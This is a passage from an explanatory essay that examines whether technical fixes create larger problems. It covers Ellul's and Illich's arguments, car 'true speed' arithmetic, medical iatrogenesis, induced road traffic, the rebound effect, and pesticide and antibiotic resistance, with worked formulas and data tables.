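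He gave two other examples, neither of which involves a harmful side effect like the disposer's. A large city needs transport, traffic control and other organisation, which allow it to grow larger, so it soon needs more of them. When an office buys bookkeeping machines, they are useless until managers reorganise the work around them.

The disposer example is weaker than it looks. Cities had been polluting rivers with sewage, a much larger source of organic waste, long before anyone used disposers. In 1914, forty years before Ellul asked his question, chemists in Manchester answered it by describing a process in which a treatment works blows air through the sewage, so that bacteria consume the waste before it reaches the river. Ellul's example includes the pollution that disposers add but stops before the treatment that reduces it. Treatment leaves sludge and uses electricity, but these are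 smaller problems than a river without oxygen.

The reasoning also has a gap. If technique creates *primarily* technical problems, some of its problems are not technical, and technique need not be the only answer to those. Even a technical cause does not require a technical remedy, since households could stop using disposers. Ellul's first law is supposed to rule this out, but it concerns technique as a whole, and a city can give up one device without retreating from technique in general. New York City, for example, banned disposers for years wherever sewage and storm water ran through the same pipes, and lifted the ban only in 1997.

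In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner gave a more concrete account of why one technique calls for another. He argued that a technology works only under certain conditions, such as having a power supply, spare parts, trained staff and suitable rules. People who adopt the technology commit themselves to meeting those conditions. Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. His account fits Ellul's office well, but it leaves more room for choice, because people can sometimes refuse the conditions or the technology. He proposed taking some technologies out of use for a time to learn what had come to depend on them.

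### The ambivalence of progress

In 1962 Ellul sent an essay, "The Technological Order", to a conference in Santa Barbara, California. According to Matlack's *Confronting the Technological Society* (2014), Ellul argued in the essay that technique as a whole had outgrown human control, even if people could still govern individual technologies. A list of well-managed technologies would therefore not have persuaded him that he was wrong.

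In *The Technological Bluff*, Ellul called technical progress ambivalent, meaning that it is a mixture of good and bad rather than good, bad or neutral. He made four claims about it: all technical progress involves some loss, at each stage it raises "more and greater problems than it solves", its harmful effects are inseparable from its beneficial ones, and it has a great number of unforeseen effects.

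The harm is often of a different kind from the benefit. Machines spare workers' muscles, but Ellul thought the pace of new factories exhausted their nerves. Tranquillisers then let people endure the strain without changing how they live. He expected this to bring on a worse crisis later. In the Sahara, roads and lorries replaced the caravans that had been a main source of wealth for the Tuareg.

Ellul supported his claim about greater problems with three examples: the misery of industrial workers, damage to the natural world, and overpopulation. He blamed the workers' misery on mechanisation and the division of labour more than on capitalists, because rapid industrialisation in the Soviet Union had produced it too. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, by contrast, traced the hazards of industrial society to its institutions.

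Ellul borrowed a case from the demographer Nathan Keyfitz to show that good and bad effects are inseparable. Europeans set up plantations in thinly populated countries and needed labourers, so they brought down the death rate. Later they found substitutes for the raw materials and mostly no longer needed the colonies, which drove them out. The population kept growing, but it had lost both its export markets and the farming that used to feed it. Fewer deaths and more mouths to feed have the same cause. But the reliance on a single crop, which made the larger population harder to support, came from decisions the planters could have made differently.

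Another of Ellul's cases is administrative. Managers respond to growing complexity by drawing up rules and organisation charts, which multiply until they contradict one another and become a hindrance themselves.

Powdered milk, which Western countries sent as food aid, had an unforeseen effect. Ellul cited a doctor's finding that most people in poor countries lack the enzymes to digest milk. He had made a much stronger claim in 1954. Countercurrents' *Jacques Ellul a Prophet for Our Tech Saturated Times* (2018) quotes him as writing that every technical application has unforeseeable secondary effects "more disastrous than the lack of the technique would have been". The seat belt refutes this claim, since nobody has found a side effect whose harm comes close to the benefit of the lives it has saved. Unforeseen effects can also be good, like the lives that America's 55-mile-per-hour speed limit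 probably saved.

### How large the new problems have to be

Whether technique raises more problems than it solves depends on the ratio *r*, the size of the problem a fix leaves compared with the one it treated. A simple series, which is an illustration and not Ellul's own, gives the total work involved. Solving one unit of problem creates *r* units more, solving those creates *r*² units, and so on, so the total is

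T = 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

Multiplying T by *r* gives the same series without its first term, so T − *r*T = 1, and T = 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| *r* | Total work to dispose of one unit | Problem remaining after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 units | 0.001 units |
| 0.9 | 10 units | 0.35 units |
| 0.99 | 100 units | 0.90 units |
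| 1 | No limit | 1 unit |
| 1.1 | No limit | 2.6 units |

In every row, each solution brings a new problem, so one cannot tell from this alone whether the series will soon die out or grow forever. At *r* = 0.9, people would still face about a third of the original trouble after ten rounds, and they might well conclude, wrongly, that the work would never end.

Ellul's argument requires *r* to be generally at least 1, and the word "greater" implies that it is above 1. He offered examples but no measurements, which he thought impossible. Because the losses from progress are usually of a different type from the gains, he warned readers against exact comparison and said that nobody could affirm, deny or quantify real progress. But if people cannot compare gains with losses, they also cannot know that the new problems are greater than the old ones.

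A defender could reply that rough comparisons do not need a common unit. Ellul remarked that it is much harder to purify the Mediterranean than to make an aeroplane fly, and few people would dispute it. But this compares difficulty, and a problem that is easy to solve may do more harm than a difficult one. If *r* measures effort, Ellul may be right about some important cases, but it would not follow that people are worse off.

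One of Ellul's three large examples can now be partly checked against later data. In the late 1980s he wrote that the world's population would double in the 35 years it would take to double the area of farmland. He also reported a general view that food production would have to triple in 25 years, though no one knew how. The population actually grew by about 60 per cent in 35 years. Food production did not triple, but the share of undernourished people in developing countries still fell from about 23 per cent in the early 1990s to about 13 per cent in the mid-2010s. Progress has since stalled.

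He also expected that lowering the birth rate would take either an ethical revolution or a dictatorship. India's forced sterilisations show that his fear was reasonable. But the average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the 1960s to about 2.3, and in most countries it fell without compulsion, as girls stayed longer in school and contraceptives became easier to get. The medicine that set off population growth also helped to slow it, because parents who expect their children to live tend to have fewer. The problem Ellul described has been shrinking, but it isn't settled, because eight billion people place heavy demands on the natural world.

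His examples are also weak evidence because he chose them. The Wolf Report, a newsletter, grants that many solutions have led to bigger problems, but questions whether any law of nature says that problems must get worse. Critics have little to write about when a remedy works, so a collection of well-known troubles will make *r* look higher than it is. A fairer test would pick the remedies before anyone knows how they will turn out. Weinberg's proposals come close to such a sample, although he picked them because he expected them to succeed. Safer cars left a smaller problem than the one they treated, cigarette filters failed and may have done harm, and the hydrogen bomb left a danger that nobody can measure well. The sample is small and uneven, but it does not support a rule that *r* is always at least 1.

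Ellul could answer that counting individual remedies is a mistake, because the worst effects come from techniques acting together. No single car causes congestion, for instance. He would be right that a tally of separate fixes may miss part of the harm, but it would also miss combined benefits, and he gave no grounds for thinking that the harms are larger.

### Whether anything else could count as an answer

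Reason's *The Technological Society*, a hostile review of Ellul's book, calls technique "an elastic term that means whatever Ellul chooses". For example, when the American critic Lewis Mumford argued that the best organisation would tend to reduce the use of certain machines, Ellul agreed but answered that this "best organization" is itself technique. If organisation, law and persuasion all count as technique whenever people use them efficiently, then almost any successful answer to a problem will be technical, and the claim that only technique can solve technique's problems becomes true by definition.

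New York's ban on garbage disposers is hard to classify. A city government made the rule and inspectors enforced it, so Ellul could have called it an administrative technique. But it also left people with one fewer machine in the kitchen. A reasonable test is whether people give something up, whoever issues the order. By that test the ban counts against Ellul, but only slightly, because the scraps then went into rubbish trucks.

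Ellul left some things outside technique. He described how technocrats react with horror to the suggestion that a country should stop building nuclear power stations and return to the energy consumption of 1954. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* argues that we need a global change in habits or values, and that learning to use this or that technique well matters little. If renunciation and changed values are real alternatives, Ellul's claim that technique's problems call for more technique can be false, and it becomes a claim about what societies will do.

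Ellul made a better argument for that version in *The Technological Bluff*. He described how experts and officials analyse a social, political or human problem until it becomes a technical one, which technique is then perfectly adequate to solve. His example was the rise in oil prices in the 1970s. Once people called it an "energy crisis", the experts argued about how safe reactors were or which source of energy was best, and took for granted that consumption would grow. Critics who questioned the growth were dismissed as ignorant or fearful. China, the Soviet Union, the United States and France all turned to nuclear power despite their political differences.

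In Ellul's account, the problem itself doesn't require a technical answer, but the people with the power to decide consider no other kind. Naess made a similar complaint about how fixes are framed. The history is less uniform than Ellul made it. The American government also answered the oil crisis with the speed limit, which required drivers to give up some time. Ellul's figures also need checking, since he put the number of new nuclear power stations at about 3,000 when the world had only some 400 reactors in operation.

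Critics have often called Ellul a determinist, and EBSCO's guide to his work reports the complaint that he underestimates people's capacity to understand and overcome the problems of technique. Ellul rejected part of this criticism, saying that he had written in 1954 to warn people while they could still act. He later argued that new techniques could serve freedom if thorough political and economic change came with them, but by 1986 he had concluded that the time for this had passed. He had in mind a revolution on anarchist lines, which is a lot to require before any problem can have a non-technical answer, and smaller acts of restraint are possible without it.

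### Schwartz and the optimists

Eugene Schwartz, an information scientist at the Illinois Institute of Technology, took a view close to Ellul's in *Overskill* (1971). He called technical remedies for social problems "quasi-solutions" because they are never complete and leave new problems behind. A hostile Kirkus review (1971) quotes his claim that "problems proliferate faster than solutions can be found to meet them".

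This is a claim about speed, and it can be true even when *r* is below 1. Suppose *r* is 0.9, and outside causes such as droughts and diseases add one unit of new problems each year. If people solve 8 units a year, they create another 7.2 in doing so. The total of new problems is then 8.2 units a year, and the backlog grows by 0.2. To keep up, people would have to solve 10 units a year, compared with only 2 if *r* were 0.5. A society can therefore fall behind even if each of its fixes does more good than harm.

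The Kirkus reviewer presumed that Schwartz wanted a return to simpler technology, and objected that the technology of Galileo's time would keep only perhaps a fifth of the present population alive. This is a strong objection to going back, but it also supports Ellul's first law, because if most people depend on modern technique for their food, no government can give it up as a whole, however bad its side effects become.

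Some optimists accept that the chain of problems is endless but are not troubled by it. In *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, the physicist Deutsch (2007) wrote that solutions are always possible. He dismissed as a "dark, neo-religious fantasy" the idea that nature offsets every apparent success with a greater hidden harm. In a later book, whose main passages Eliason copies in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, Deutsch argued that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge, and that new problems will never stop arriving but none is insurmountable.

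Deutsch's argument does not settle whether the problems shrink. A problem may be soluble in principle even if nobody finds the necessary knowledge in time, and the number of problems can grow even if each one is soluble. His position is also hard to test. He recommended treating every failure to improve as a failure to find the solution, so no failure could show that a solution did not exist. This may be sound advice to researchers, because people who assume that a problem is insoluble will not look for an answer.

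The venture capitalist Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, comes closest to Ellul's wording. He believes there is no material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology", that more technology cannot solve. His examples include vaccines for pandemics, electric light for darkness and, as in Weinberg's letters about Watts, air conditioning for heat. A critic writing for the Genetic Literacy Project complained that the manifesto offers assertions instead of evidence. The list of examples also omits problems that technology clearly caused, which are the ones in dispute.

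Andreessen does take up such a problem elsewhere in the manifesto, where he points out that carbon emissions per person in the United States are lower than they were a hundred years ago. But the country's population has roughly tripled since then, so its total emissions are much higher, and warming depends on the total.

Ellul and Andreessen partly agree about what technique can do. Ellul granted that it can solve most of the problems people face if they devote enough money and skilled workers to them. Andreessen agrees that technological advances feed on themselves, which is nearly Ellul's second law, but he welcomes this because each advance makes the next problem easier to solve. If problems grow by 10 per cent in each round and people become 20 per cent more productive at solving them, the effort needed falls by about 8 per cent a round. But the harm people suffer before a solution arrives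 still grows by 10 per cent a round unless solutions also come sooner. Andreessen's claim also covers only material problems, whereas much of the harm that concerned Ellul was lost freedom, strained nerves and broken communities.

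## Tools that defeat their own purpose past a threshold

Ellul thought that technical progress raises greater problems at every stage. Ivan Illich, writing about twenty years later, thought that a tool does real good up to a certain scale of use and harm beyond it. Illich was a Catholic priest who directed a research centre in Mexico. Cayley writes in *Ivan Illich* that Illich withdrew from Church service after the Vatican banned the centre, and turned to criticising schools, medicine and other modern institutions. Illich counted these institutions as tools along with machines, so his "tool" is nearly as broad as Ellul's "technique".

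### Two watersheds and a monopoly

In 1973 Illich described two watersheds in the life of an institution. At the first, new knowledge solves a clearly stated problem and people can measure the gain. He dated medicine's first watershed to about 1913, when a patient with a common disease began to have a better than even chance of getting an effective treatment from a trained doctor. This success then becomes a reason to expand the institution everywhere. Past the second watershed, which he put in the mid-1950s for medicine, further expansion does more harm than good.

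Between the two, the tool changes its surroundings until people cannot do without it, which Illich called a radical monopoly. Cars have a radical monopoly when everyone needs one because nobody can reach work or the shops on foot, whereas a company has an ordinary monopoly when everyone who wants a car must buy from it. In *Energy and Equity* (1973), Illich gave the example of ambulances, which let clinics move further away than parents can carry a sick child. He also described South American countries where schools, employers and public offices turned away people without shoes, although they had walked perfectly well barefoot or in sandals. Winner made a similar point about the conditions a technology imposes on its users, but Illich added that the older alternatives stop working even for people who never adopted the new tool.

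Illich called the final stage counterproductivity. *Medical Nemesis*, his book on medicine, defines it as a state in which using an institution deprives society of what the institution was supposed to provide. He distinguished it from declining marginal utility, where each extra dollar buys less health than the last, but still some, and from externalities, where the harm falls on something other than the tool's purpose. Exhaust fumes are an externality of cars, but cars are counterproductive only if they make it harder to get around.

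Suppose, for illustration, that *x* units of medical care give a society 10*x* − *x*² units of health. Each extra unit of care helps less than the one before, but total health rises until it peaks at 25 when *x* is 5, and then falls. The society would be healthier with no medicine at all only if *x* were above 10. Illich's second watershed is the peak, so passing it would be a reason to cut back to 5, not to abolish medicine. Showing that an institution has passed it requires evidence that the last units do more harm than good, not just that the institution is expensive or injures some people.

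### The car that goes five miles an hour

Illich's best-known evidence is a calculation about cars. He wrote that the typical American man spends more than 1,600 hours a year driving his car, parking it, looking for it and earning the money to pay for it, and travels 7,500 miles. That works out to about 4.7 miles an hour, a little faster than walking.

The arithmetic is right, but Illich gave no source for the 1,600 hours, and they are hard to reconstruct. At 27 miles an hour, driving 7,500 miles takes 278 hours. A car in the early 1970s cost roughly 15 cents a mile to own and run, and an average worker earned about $4 an hour, so paying for those miles took about 280 hours of work before tax. Even if the car cost twice as much, driving it and working to pay for it would take only about 840 hours. The remaining 760 hours, about two hours a day, would have to be spent parking, idling and looking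 for the car.

If *v* is the driving speed, *c* the cost per mile and *w* the driver's hourly pay after tax, each mile takes 1/*v* hours to drive and *c*/*w* hours to earn. The true speed is therefore

speed = 1 / (1/*v* + *c*/*w*)

A fair estimate of the average cost of driving is 70 cents a mile, the rate the US Internal Revenue Service allowed for business driving in 2025. The median American wage is about $24 an hour, or perhaps $20 after tax. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, put the average speed of household car travel in 2001 at 44 kilometres an hour, or about 27 miles an hour.

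| | Illich's figures | Median wage today | US federal minimum wage today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles a year | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Hours driving | Not given | 278 | 278 |
| Hours earning the cost | Not given | 263 | 784 |
| Total hours | 1,600 | 541 | 1,062 |
| True speed, miles an hour | 4.7 | 13.9 | 7.1 |

Adding 100 hours for parking and repairs lowers the median driver's effective speed to about 12 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a bicycle. The driver's wage affects the result most. Someone on the minimum wage would do better to cycle, if the distances and roads allowed it, although low-paid drivers usually save money by buying older cars.

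The formula also casts doubt on Illich's threshold. He claimed that everywhere in the world, people began to run short of time once some vehicle went faster than 15 miles an hour. Going at 30 miles an hour instead of 15 saves two minutes a mile, which is worth about 67 cents to someone who takes home $20 an hour but only 10 cents to someone who takes home $3. The speed at which going faster stops being worth the extra cost therefore varies with income. Illich's own history does not fit 15 miles an hour either, since he thought passenger trains best balanced time spent and time saved in the mid-nineteenth century, when some of them ran several times faster than that.

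A better argument for Illich's view is that cars create the distances they cover. He said that people without motor transport spend 3 to 8 per cent of their time getting about. At 5 per cent of waking hours, a walker covers about 1,000 miles a year. The American driver goes more than seven times as far, but some of those miles lead to shops and jobs that would have been nearby if nobody had cars. The calculation cannot separate these miles from miles to places people could never have reached before. Travel surveys from many countries suggest that people spend roughly an hour a day travelling, whether they are rich or poor. That contradicts Illich's claim that travel time grows in proportion to speed, but it supports his suspicion that faster vehicles save little time because people use the speed to go further.

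### Three kinds of harm from medicine

Iatrogenesis means harm caused by treatment. *Medical Nemesis* distinguishes three kinds:

- **Clinical iatrogenesis** is direct injury to patients from drugs, operations, infections caught in hospital and mistakes.
- **Social iatrogenesis** is damage to health from the way a society organises medicine. People come to depend on professionals for care they once gave one another, and treatment makes it easier to put up with the working conditions that made them ill.
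- **Cultural iatrogenesis** is the loss of people's own ability to cope with pain, disability and death.

Illich thought that remedies for these harms tend to cause more of them. For example, doctors who fear malpractice suits order extra tests and treatments to protect themselves, and these injure more patients. If he was right that this loop reinforces itself, medicine is a case of escalation.

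His figures for clinical harm came from American hospitals. One patient in five at a typical research hospital became ill from treatment, and one in thirty of those patients died, or about one death per 150 admissions. Later studies also find a great deal of harm. In 2023 David Bates and colleagues reported that care had harmed patients in nearly a quarter of 2,809 admissions to Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Seven patients died from the harm, or one per 400 admissions. Reviewers judged about a quarter of all the harmful events preventable. Estimates of preventable deaths in all American hospitals run from about 22,000 a year to over 250,000, and the highest ones extrapolate from very few cases.

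On the benefit side, Earl Ford and colleagues estimated in 2007 that coronary heart disease killed about 340,000 fewer Americans in 2000 than it would have at 1980 death rates. They attributed about 47 per cent of the fall, or some 160,000 deaths, to medical treatment, and most of the rest to changes in risk factors such as smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure. The hospital estimates leave out unavoidable side effects and harm from drugs taken at home, so the two sets of figures don't fully account for medicine's benefits and harms. But American life expectancy has risen from about 72 years when Illich wrote to about 79, and it is hard to believe that medicine reduced it overall.

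*Medical Nemesis* also made claims that later research could check. Illich wrote that doctors wanted to treat 10 to 20 million Americans for high blood pressure, and that the drugs would do most of them far more harm than good. In 2016 Dena Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials and found that lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg cut strokes by about 27 per cent and deaths by 13 per cent, though the benefit is smaller and less certain for people whose pressure is only slightly raised. Illich also wrote that half of breast cancer patients survived five years whatever doctors did. About nine in ten American patients do now. Early detection inflates that figure, because the count starts sooner, but the death rate from breast cancer has fallen by more than 40 per cent since 1989.

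Illich's claims about the past were better supported. He pointed out that nearly 90 per cent of the fall in children's deaths from scarlet fever, diphtheria, whooping cough and measles between 1860 and 1965 came before antibiotics and widespread immunisation, and he attributed the fall mainly to better food. This shows that medicine did less good than people assumed, but not that it did harm. It also weakens the idea of a first watershed, because an institution that never helped much could not have reached a peak of usefulness and then declined.

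Evidence about the benefit of additional care is scarcer. From 1974 to 1982 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned families to insurance plans that covered all or only part of their bills. People with free care used around 30 per cent more of it and on average ended up no healthier, although poor people with high blood pressure did benefit. In Illich's terms, the marginal utility of care had declined almost to zero.

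Thyroid cancer screening in South Korea is a clearer example of the second watershed. Around 2000, doctors there began offering ultrasound scans of the thyroid along with other cancer tests. By 2011 they were diagnosing thyroid cancer at fifteen times the 1993 rate, yet deaths from it had hardly changed. Most of the new cases were small tumours that would never have caused trouble. Surgeons removed all or part of the gland anyway, which left many patients on hormone pills for life and a few with damaged vocal cords. In 2014 a group of doctors publicly warned against the scans, and within about a year thyroid operations fell by roughly a third.

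Researchers have shown that particular practices have passed the second threshold, but Illich only asserted that medicine as a whole had. He also made the general claim hard to test by arguing that measurements of medical output leave out what people do for themselves, so they cannot show whether a society's total effectiveness is rising or falling, and that only political judgment can assess the balance. Ellul's refusal to compare gains and losses made his claims hard to test too. There is little evidence of social and cultural harm beyond surveys. *Medical Nemesis* notes that 75 per cent of people questioned between 1943 and 1951 said they had been ill in the past month, while 95 per cent in a 1972 study felt unwell in the past fortnight. These were separate surveys, and a difference in the questions could explain the gap.

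One failed forecast does support him. The planners of Britain's National Health Service expected its annual cost to fall as treatment reduced illness. Spending has instead grown about tenfold in real terms, partly because treatment succeeds and people who survive a heart attack live to need care for something else.

### Roads that fill with traffic

Road widening is the best-measured example of a fix that feeds the problem it is meant to solve. Duranton and Turner estimated the elasticity of driving with respect to road space, which is the percentage by which traffic grows when a city's motorway lanes grow by 1 per cent. An elasticity of 0 means that new lanes bring no new traffic and congestion eases, while an elasticity of 1 means that traffic grows as fast as the lanes and each lane stays as full as before.

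The effect of roads on driving is hard to measure because governments build roads where they expect traffic, or sometimes where a declining city needs help. Cities with more roads could therefore have more traffic even if roads had no effect on driving. To get round this problem, Duranton and Turner compared 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 using three old maps: a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, the railways of 1898, and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. All three help predict where the interstates are today, but the people who built the railways were not anticipating the traffic of the 1980s. If cities with more of these old routes have more driving today, after allowing for population and geography, the likely reason is that they have more roads.

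The preferred estimate of the elasticity is 1.03. Comparing cities directly gave 0.86, and comparing changes over time gave 1.00. The similar answers are reassuring because the methods have different weaknesses, but the statistical margin around 1.03 runs from about 0.8 to 1.25, which fits a modest easing of congestion or a slight worsening as well as no change. The extra traffic came from residents who drove more, businesses that ran more lorries, and people who moved to the city. Little of it came from other roads. Adding buses did not reduce driving either, presumably because other drivers took up the space that bus passengers left. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* reports later studies of Japan and of 545 European cities that also found an elasticity of about 1.

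In terms of the ratio *r*, widening a road leaves about as much congestion as it was meant to relieve. This is less damning than counterproductivity, because the new drivers get journeys they wanted. New lanes also explain only a small part of the growth in traffic. Between 1983 and 2003, motorway lanes in the average metropolitan area grew by 12 per cent while traffic on them doubled, and even at an elasticity of 1, 12 per cent more lanes would bring only about 12 per cent more traffic.

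Duranton and Turner concluded that neither more roads nor more public transport is likely to relieve congestion. Charging drivers can reduce it. Stockholm began a trial charge for entering the city centre in January 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most of the traffic came back when the trial ended that summer. The city made the charge permanent in 2007, and traffic fell again and stayed lower. In January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter lower Manhattan at busy times, and about 11 per cent fewer vehicles entered in the first year. Both schemes depend on cameras and electronic payment, but they work because some people give up a car journey, so they count as restraint, like New York's ban on waste disposers.

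### The rebound effect

Induced traffic resembles what economists call the rebound effect, in which people use more of something once it becomes cheaper or easier to use, and so lose part of the expected saving. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year in a car that does 25 miles to the gallon, burning 400 gallons. A new car that does 50 should save 200 gallons. But each mile now costs half as much in fuel, so the driver goes 12,000 miles and burns 240 gallons. The extra driving uses up 40 of the 200 gallons that should have been saved, a rebound of 20 per cent.

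If the driver doubles the distance to 20,000 miles, the rebound reaches 100 per cent. Beyond that distance, the efficient car burns more fuel than the old one. In general, this happens when a 1 per cent improvement in efficiency increases use by more than 1 per cent. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that it had happened with coal, because better steam engines made coal power worth using in many more places. It is most likely when fuel is a large part of the total cost and many people want more of the service than they can afford.

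Drivers in rich countries meet neither condition. Fuel is a small part of what a car costs, and people have limited time to drive, so most estimates of their rebound lie between about 5 and 40 per cent. Risk compensation with seat belts also seems to be well below 100 per cent. Duranton and Turner's elasticity for new motorway lanes in cities, however, amounts to a rebound of about 103 per cent.

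### Illich's remedy and the objections to it

Illich described efforts to cure these tools' failures with more research and management as escalation, and he thought even good reforms could entrench a radical monopoly. On this view, safer cars make people trust cars more and so leave less room for people who walk. He said patients who organise to demand better care would help only if their efforts led to a sizable cut in medicine's total output.

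Illich proposed limits on use, chosen by political means. For traffic, this meant that no motor vehicle in a city should go faster than a bicycle. A speed limit applies to rich and poor alike, whereas he objected that higher fuel prices make driving a privilege. Congestion charges often draw the same complaint. He was not against industry as such. He admired the bicycle, which carries a person three or four times as fast as walking for a fifth of the energy, and he thought vaccination, sanitation and some complex medical services could fit into the society he wanted.

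Reason's *Political Nemesis*, a critical review, asks how much medicine is too much and who should decide. Illich would reply that analysis can identify the range in which a tool becomes a radical monopoly, and that each community must then vote on how much of it to accept. But a majority that depends on cars may well vote for more roads. His only answer to this was that people would have to come to see things differently, which is the change of attitude Weinberg hoped to do without.

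A speed limit also does the most harm where cars have the most complete monopoly on travel. A limit of 15 miles an hour in Los Angeles would cut many workers off from their jobs long before employers and shops moved closer. People who cannot walk or cycle would lose more than others. Illich admitted that the transition would be painful and thought it should be gradual.

More modest limits are possible, but they are also unpopular. In September 2023 Wales lowered the default speed limit on built-up streets from 30 miles an hour to 20. Casualties on streets with limits of 20 or 30 fell by about a quarter over the following year, but more than 450,000 people in a country of about three million signed a petition against the change. The Welsh government then let councils return some roads to 30.

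## Pests and microbes that adapt to each new remedy

Insects, weeds and bacteria become resistant to remedies through natural selection, whereas new motorway lanes fill up because people choose to drive more. A poison that kills most of a population leaves the individuals it cannot kill to breed. People then need a new poison to get the same control as before, and later another. Critics of pesticides call this sequence a treadmill.

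### How resistance spreads

In a field of weeds, one plant in a million may carry a mutation that lets it survive a herbicide. When the farmer sprays, most of the other plants die, and the survivor sets seed with less competition and passes on the mutation. After some years the farmer notices more survivors and raises the dose, which kills the weakly resistant plants and spares the strongly resistant ones. When the dose can go no higher, the farmer switches to another compound and the process starts again. The Weed Science Society of America dates the first reports of resistant weeds to the 1950s.

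The simplest model follows the odds of resistance, meaning the number of resistant individuals divided by the number of ordinary ones. If a resistant individual leaves *w* times as many offspring as an ordinary one, the odds multiply by *w* in each generation:

odds after *n* generations = starting odds × *w*ⁿ

Biologists call *w* relative fitness. If a spray kills none of the resistant insects, *w* is 2 when it kills half the ordinary ones and 10 when it kills 90 per cent of them.

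| Resistant at the start | Generations to even odds, *w* = 2 | Generations to even odds, *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3 |

In this model, a more effective spray brings on resistance sooner. Resistance is also hard to detect early. With a *w* of 2 and a starting frequency of one in a million, fewer than one individual in 100 is resistant after 13 of the 20 generations.

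After spraying stops, resistance may decline more slowly than it spread. Resistance often has a disadvantage, such as slower growth. If resistant plants leave 10 per cent fewer offspring than ordinary ones, resistance takes 87 generations to fall from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent, or 87 years for a weed that breeds once a year. If resistance has no disadvantage, it may not decline at all.

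### The pesticide treadmill

The American entomologist Robert van den Bosch popularised the term "pesticide treadmill" in *The Pesticide Conspiracy* (1978). He meant not only resistance but also the loss of natural enemies, since a spray that kills many kinds of insect also kills the predators and parasites that eat the pest. *Pesticides do not significantly reduce arthropod pest densities in the presence of natural enemies* reports that pesticides lowered pest numbers where effective natural enemies were absent, but had no significant effect where such enemies were present. In the accompanying simulations, pests rebounded even when the spray killed their enemies at only half the rate it killed the pests.

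The loss of predators can also turn a harmless insect into a pest. *Indirect Effect of Pesticides on Insects and Other Arthropods* reports that cotton growers in Sudan and Mexico, and later in Australia, had outbreaks of these secondary pests after they began using DDT. One was the silverleaf whitefly, which predators and parasitic wasps had kept scarce. *Broad spectrum pesticide application alters natural enemy communities* cites an estimate that secondary pests accounted for 20 per cent of late-season pesticide costs in cotton. The same article notes that crop losses to pests have hardly changed in 30 to 40 years, although farmers use more pesticide. But researchers usually measure losses as a share of the potential harvest, and harvests have grown a great deal, so the steady losses don't prove that the extra pesticide was futile.

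About 630 species of insects, mites and related animals now resist at least one pesticide, compared with 543 in 2002. The International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database (2026) listed 546 cases in April, each being one weed species resistant to one of the ways in which herbicides kill. Weeds have overcome 21 of the 31 known ways. Heap, in *The occurrence of herbicide-resistant weeds worldwide*, had counted 183 cases in the mid-1990s, and *Global perspective of herbicide-resistant weeds* (2014) gave 404. The list has therefore grown by roughly 12 cases a year both before and after 2014. Fungi have adapted too, and EPPO (2026), the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, has validated 479 cases of resistance to fungicides.

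Monsanto began selling glyphosate as Roundup in 1974. It kills nearly all plants, so farmers at first sprayed it mainly where no crop was growing. In 1996 Monsanto introduced soybeans engineered to survive it, which let farmers spray whole fields during the season, and many stopped using other herbicides. Some 71 weed species had already evolved resistance to the triazines, an older group of herbicides, but these weeds mattered less once American farmers switched to glyphosate-tolerant crops, as *Global perspective of herbicide-resistant weeds* points out.

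In 1997 Monsanto scientists argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to the herbicide glyphosate in the field, since hardly any had done so in over twenty years of use. By then researchers had already found resistant ryegrass in Australia. Resistant horseweed appeared in Delaware in 2000, and resistant Palmer amaranth, a pigweed, appeared in Georgia a few years later. Resistant Palmer amaranth often carries dozens of extra copies of the gene for the enzyme that glyphosate blocks, so it makes more of the enzyme than the spray can disable. About 60 weed species now resist glyphosate.

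Seed companies responded with "stacked" crops that tolerate both glyphosate and an older herbicide, such as dicamba. Dicamba drifts easily, and in 2017 it damaged about 3.6 million acres of American soybeans that lacked the tolerance. Farmers who feared drift from their neighbours' fields therefore had a reason to buy the tolerant seed. Federal courts struck down approvals for these dicamba sprays in 2020 and 2024. By 2020, researchers in Tennessee had also confirmed that some Palmer amaranth survived dicamba.

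Glyphosate-tolerant crops gave farmers perhaps ten years of easy and valuable weed control, but then the weeds returned, along with a new problem of herbicide drift. Chemical companies gained a market for replacement herbicides. *What Socio-Economic and Political Factors Lead to Global Pesticide Dependence?* argues that resistance gives the industry a motive to promote new products, which deepens farmers' dependence. If that is right, the companies have little reason to want this cycle to end.

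### Antibiotics and deaths from resistance

Bacteria often resist a new antibiotic within a year or so of its introduction.

| Antibiotic | First used | First resistant infections reported |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1941 | 1942 |
| Vancomycin | 1958 | 1988 |
| Methicillin | 1960 | 1961 |
| Linezolid | 2000 | 2001 |
| Daptomycin | 2003 | 2004 |

Drugs can remain useful after the first report of resistance, and doctors still prescribe every drug in the table except methicillin, which close relatives replaced. Penicillin still kills the bacteria that cause strep throat and syphilis after more than eighty years of use. Resistance to vancomycin took the longest to appear, partly because doctors used little of it before the 1980s and because bacteria need several genes working together to resist it.

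The most thorough estimates of deaths from bacterial resistance come from Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*. They attribute 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to resistance, meaning deaths that would not have happened if the bacteria had been susceptible to the drugs. Their larger figure, 4.71 million, counts deaths that would not have happened if patients with resistant infections had had no infection at all. They forecast 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050 and about 39 million in total from 2025 to 2050. The World Health Organization (WHO) repeated the 39 million forecast in November 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques : l'OMS alerte sur un risque de 39 millions de morts* (2026).

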